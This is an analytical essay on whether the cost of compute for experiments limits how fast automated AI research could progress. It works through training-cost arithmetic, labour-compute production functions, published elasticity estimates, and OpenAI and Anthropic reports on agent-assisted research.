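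The leading laboratories spend far more. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, the company spends as much every 75 seconds as the 2016 search would cost on 2026 hardware ($94,000). Only part of that spending pays for research, because the total includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

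Much of the world's AI compute is still outside the top laboratories, where Epoch AI lists uses including robotics, biology and recommender systems. But Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic grew their compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. If that continues, less will be left for everyone else to rent. The economic effects depend on how far researchers can make up for experiments they can't run by thinking more.

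### AlphaEvolve as a cloud service

In July 2026, Google Cloud put AlphaEvolve on general sale. Previously, only selected customers in fields such as logistics, chip design and genomics could use it. Customers provide a working program and a way to score new versions, then run those versions themselves (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). The Chinese technology site IT168 reports that Google charges by the size of the task and the length of the search.

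Customers pay Google for the proposals and pay separately to evaluate them. If each candidate needs 24 GPU-hours of training, testing 1,000 of them costs about $66,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, on top of what Google charges to generate them.

Open-source systems such as ShinkaEvolve and LEVI can already run small searches for around $5 to $12, but a company may prefer Google's service because it doesn't have to assemble or maintain the system itself. The company still has to write a good scoring function, which can take experts months.

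Proposals will probably become an even smaller part of the total cost. Suppose a candidate costs 8 cents to write and $4 to train. If Roodman and Bye's two trends continue for two years, a candidate of the same quality will cost about a twentieth of a cent to write and about $1.70 to train. Many users will buy proposals from stronger models, so their total spending on language models may not fall.

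### Old problems get cheaper while the frontier moves away

CIFAR-10 is the same size as it was in 2016, so repeating an old search on it gets cheaper whenever compute prices fall or methods improve. An improvement to frontier language models, however, has to work at a scale that keeps growing. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable AI models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

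Our World in Data gives GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training Astra on H100s would take

**9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 660 million GPU-hours**

At $2.74 per GPU-hour, this comes to $1.8 billion. OpenAI probably paid less per operation, since it has newer chips and could use lower precision.

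Nobody would test every new idea at that size. One success that König and colleagues cite involved predicting a large model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Here is what different fractions of Astra's training run would take on H100s:

| Size of test | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Time on four H100s | Time on 5,448 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 660,000 | $1.8 million | 19 years | 5 days |
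| A hundredth | 6.6 million | $18 million | 190 years | 7 weeks |
| Full size | 660 million | $1.8 billion | 19,000 years | 14 years |

A fair comparison also needs a run of the unmodified model, which doubles the compute required. A group with four GPUs could not run the pair of tests even at a thousandth of the scale, but a national supercomputer could if its operators set aside all other work for ten days.

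The gap widens each year if the trends hold. Training runs grow fivefold a year and compute gets 1.53 times cheaper, so a test at a fixed fraction of frontier scale costs about 3.3 times as much each year. After three years, the thousandth-scale run would cost about $63 million, while repeating the 2016 search would cost about $26,000, down from $94,000. Rental prices for compute rose in 2026, so compute may get cheaper more slowly than this, and both costs would then be higher.

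Better forecasting could slow the rise by letting researchers rely on smaller tests. Some improvements, such as a faster kernel that produces the same output, don't need a frontier-scale training run. The people who find an improvement also don't have to confirm it themselves. Muon, for example, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and companies with far larger budgets later used it to train their own models.

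## Forecasts: does the cost of experiments limit the pace of AI research?

If AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers, one company could run a great many of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. These systems would all need GPUs to test their ideas, but the supply of GPUs would grow far more slowly than the number of systems. Some forecasters expect this shortage to limit progress to a few times today's pace, while others expect it to matter little until progress is tens of times faster. The only direct estimate from company data supports either view, depending on whether researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models.

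Some older forecasts used the computation needed to rerun biological evolution as an upper bound on what it would take to create human-level AI, since repeating a search that has already produced intelligence should be enough. But evolution changes organisms at random, while researchers and language models choose what to test, so the bound is little help in predicting how fast research could go in the next few years.

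### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this production function:

**Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r)**

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight on compute is *a*, a number between 0 and 1. How easily one input can replace the other depends on *r*, and economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If K and L both equal 1 today, so does Y.

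When σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so Lʳ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term is left, and Y = a^(1/r) × K. With *a* = 0.5, that gives:

- **σ = 0.5:** r = −1, so Y can never exceed 0.5⁻¹ × K = 2K
- **σ = 0.8:** r = −0.25, so Y can never exceed 0.5⁻⁴ × K = 16K

At σ = 1 the formula becomes Kᵃ × L^(1−a). It has no ceiling at this or any higher value of σ. The table shows the pace of progress, relative to today's, if labour grows and compute stays fixed.

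| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

Doubling the labour gives almost the same result in every column, so small changes in staffing reveal very little about where the ceiling is.

The ceiling also depends on *a*. If a company divides its budget efficiently, *a* equals compute's current share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the other two thirds, the ceilings fall to 1.5K and about 5K.

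A search method that needs a tenth of the compute per result has the same effect as ten times as many chips. It raises the two ceilings from 2 and 16 times today's pace to 20 and 160 times. With only today's labour, the same saving would raise the pace 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5, because there would be too few researchers to use the extra experiments. Reducing the compute that search needs therefore becomes more valuable as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

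However, saving compute on small experiments helps less if the results must still be confirmed at large scale. If a laboratory spends half its compute on small tests and half on confirming the winners at large scale, cutting the compute for small tests by a factor of ten still leaves 55 percent of the original total. This is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as many chips. Weight sharing saved a lot of compute in image-classifier searches, but it does not reduce the compute needed to confirm an improvement to a large language model.

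### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute prices and the compute used for training. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee:

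**ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant**

This gave σ = 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a limited supply of compute does not put a ceiling on the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model:

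**E = x × (research compute / training compute)**

Here *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is within the margin of error of zero. A σ of zero would mean extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The price of a GPU-hour fell relative to the cost of a researcher's time, while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive.

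To work out what this means for runaway progress, Whitfill and Wu used a standard model of how ideas accumulate:

**growth in A = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ**

A is the quality of algorithms, θ is a constant, φ measures whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms also mean more researchers. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1, which some evidence suggests is possible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so progress accelerates without limit only if φ alone is greater than 1. But then the progress of a fixed team of humans would also accelerate without limit, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

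Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because their assumption fixes the number of such experiments in advance.

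The estimate based on raw compute is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, but by less than the margin of error. With *a* = 0.5, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace, so compute would not limit research much for a long time.

### Davidson's case that the bottleneck is weak

Before that study, the debate relied mostly on figures from other industries. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He reports that economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace, and he gives several reasons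 for expecting a higher ceiling in AI research.

The industrial data cover too narrow a range. Researchers typically estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and forecasters then apply it to a millionfold increase in labour. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. AI systems doing research might think fast enough to reorganise their work in days.

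Davidson also argues that factory data cover only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every colleague were as good as the best one. The median guess was six times faster. Very capable researchers could choose better experiments, stop bad ones earlier and learn more from small models. They also need only one productive route, so if large experiments are the bottleneck, they can work on data or on the software around a model instead.

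Davidson's most direct argument is that the supply of experiments is not fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. One objection is that the best models improve as well, so the number of experiments near their size stays the same. Davidson answers that this number has fallen for a decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

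He concludes that *r* is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at at least 32 times today's pace. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could, within a year, have the same effect as 100,000 times more training compute.

Much of this rests on intuition about researchers who don't exist yet. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible after asking AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help, but none of them has ever had it. Tests of current agents don't settle the question either. METR's agents stalled on the NanoGPT speedrun with money left, and Epoch AI's seemed to lack good ideas more than GPU time. But these agents may just not have been good enough at research for compute to be the main limit.

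His argument from the past decade has a more specific weakness. Large experiments became scarcer relative to the largest runs, but those runs also grew enormously. If that growth caused much of the measured improvement in algorithms, the past decade doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

### Gains that appear only in large models

Some evidence suggests that they did. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

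Researchers trained small Transformers and removed or replaced one modern component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the Transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time raised the total to only about 76 times.

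Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest quality target to 29 times at a stricter one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
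| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Other changes, which help equally at every size | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The improved balance in the second row is called Chinchilla scaling, after the DeepMind model that introduced it. The total is 6.5 times lower than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data and many small inventions might explain the gap.

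The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the result is sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. But if the pattern holds, a company that kept training the same Transformer architecture with more and more compute would appear to make steady algorithmic progress relative to an LSTM, without inventing anything. This apparent progress would stop if the company's compute stopped growing.

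### Why this matters for small proxy tasks

Searches that score candidates on small models can also miss designs that are better only at larger scale. Suppose design A is 1.2 times as efficient as the standard design at every size. Design B is only 0.9 times as efficient on the small models, but its relative efficiency rises by half with every tenfold increase in compute. The search would choose A, but at a thousand times the compute, B would be 0.9 × 1.5³ ≈ 3 times as efficient as the standard design, while A would still be only 1.2 times as efficient.

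Training every candidate at two sizes could reveal B. But if the larger size takes ten times the compute, the search uses 11 times as much compute as training at the smaller size alone. Noise in either score also makes the trend uncertain, and a laboratory would have to assume that the trend continues far beyond the sizes it tested.

Small experiments would have revealed some past advances but not others. The Transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM in small models, so a search using small models could have found it, though not shown how important it would become. The benefit of Chinchilla scaling was almost invisible at the sizes where researchers first studied the balance between parameters and training text, and became clear only in larger runs. Small experiments can also overstate a benefit. For example, the Evolved Transformer's advantage shrank in larger models.

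Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make large gains harder to discover as well as harder to use. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases and might learn to do it better. Better extrapolation would increase *x* in Whitfill and Wu's formula. A constant *x* doesn't change their conclusions, but if AI researchers could keep raising it, the number of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

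### The dispute over how fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer with a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of all progress measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72 percent of the progress they could account for. The second estimate leaves much less for the steady flow of smaller inventions that AI researchers might speed up.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, makes a similar argument about recent years. Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, it estimates, better architectures and optimizers have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, the post uses Karpathy's small language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost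 about $43,000. The author's rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving is:

**6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600**

These factors are guesses that the author chose to fit the total. Still, they show that a large fall in cost does not require a large improvement in learning algorithms.

Other estimates are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold improvement each year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and another of tenfold for the whole development process. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach pointed out in a forum comment that his team's study and the one by Ho and colleagues cover only 2012 to 2023. Both therefore leave out Muon, several methods for handling long texts, and the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress.

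### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every human workday. The median researcher uses more than $600 of language-model time a day at public prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

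If a day of agent work equalled a day of human work, OpenAI's research labour would have grown 4.1-fold. With *a* = 0.5, the production function then predicts progress 1.6 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and twice as fast at σ = 1. The actual increase in labour is probably smaller, because people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

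OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. An episode in August suggests that it already matters. New security rules restricted where researchers could run the Astra model, and over the next week the GPU time for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed time. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, though the figures don't show how valuable those uses were.

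Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also makes compute a condition, arguing that present trends point to an AI system that can develop its own successor "given enough compute". According to The Decoder, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress in the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

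Anthropic's researchers reported being about four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. It guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough, and interprets a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying about eight times.

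Putting these three figures into the production function shows what each would imply about the ceiling:

| Labour speedup needed to double progress | σ if *a* = 0.5 | Ceiling | σ if *a* = 2/3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 0.51 | 2.1 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 0.59 | 2.7 | 1 | None |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 0.74 | 7.3 | above 1 | None |

This assumes that one researcher working at five times the speed is equivalent to five researchers, which probably understates the value of speed. Even so, the disagreement about a modest doubling of progress is about whether there is a ceiling at all. The answer also depends on compute's share of spending, which the laboratories don't publish.

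### Forecasting models with experiments in them

Cunningham and colleagues include experiments, training compute, data and human labour in their model of AI progress. They ask when improvements in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

**return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1**

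They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

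Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If research became four times as productive over that period, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent exceeds it. But the fourfold gain applies to people's work, and research also needs experiments. With *a* = 0.5, fixed compute and σ between 0.5 and 1, four times the labour makes research only 1.6 to 2 times as productive. That is 3 to 4 percent per point, which is below even the 7 percent threshold.

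Models that leave out experiments forecast faster progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appeared. They caution that their figure for the return to research may be too high because it comes from years when compute was growing quickly. By contrast, in the production function with *a* = 0.5 and fixed compute, a tenfold pace is impossible at σ = 0.5 and takes about 4,100 times today's labour at σ = 0.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also excludes experiments from its model, and acknowledges that they could be a bottleneck.

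### Predictions that could be checked

The two sides expect research budgets to change differently. As AI makes research labour cheaper, experiments should take a growing share of spending if σ is below 1, and a shrinking share if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide spending between people, experiments and running agents. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the increase could be large or trivial compared with its spending on experiments.

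A direct test would give research teams different amounts of labour and compute at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using agents for the extra labour, which would be cheaper than hiring people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers at laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But for any σ from 0.5 to 1, doubling labour alone raises the predicted pace to between 1.33 and 1.41 times today's, and managers cannot guess precisely enough to distinguish values in that range. With a hundred times the labour, the predicted pace ranges from 2 to 10 times today's, so only a very large increase in labour would help to estimate σ.

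Companies that train large models could also use their existing records to check how small a useful experiment can be. If Davidson is right, researchers should be able to rely on tests that use an ever smaller fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. If large experiments are the bottleneck, that fraction should stop shrinking, and more of the methods that do best in small tests should fail at larger scale.

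OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both could happen without faster progress if the automated researchers spent most of their time waiting for GPUs. In an August 2025 METR survey on the pace of progress, experts gave a 20 percent chance, and experienced forecasters an 8 percent chance, that effective compute (hardware and algorithms combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

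Even if AI progress clearly accelerated, the cause would be hard to identify. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's measure of its own models' capabilities began rising 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast in 2026, depending on where the company places the break in the trend. More chips, better algorithms or more AI labour could each have contributed. The clearest evidence would come from a leading laboratory that ran many more AI agents on a fixed supply of chips, but the leading laboratories are all buying more chips.
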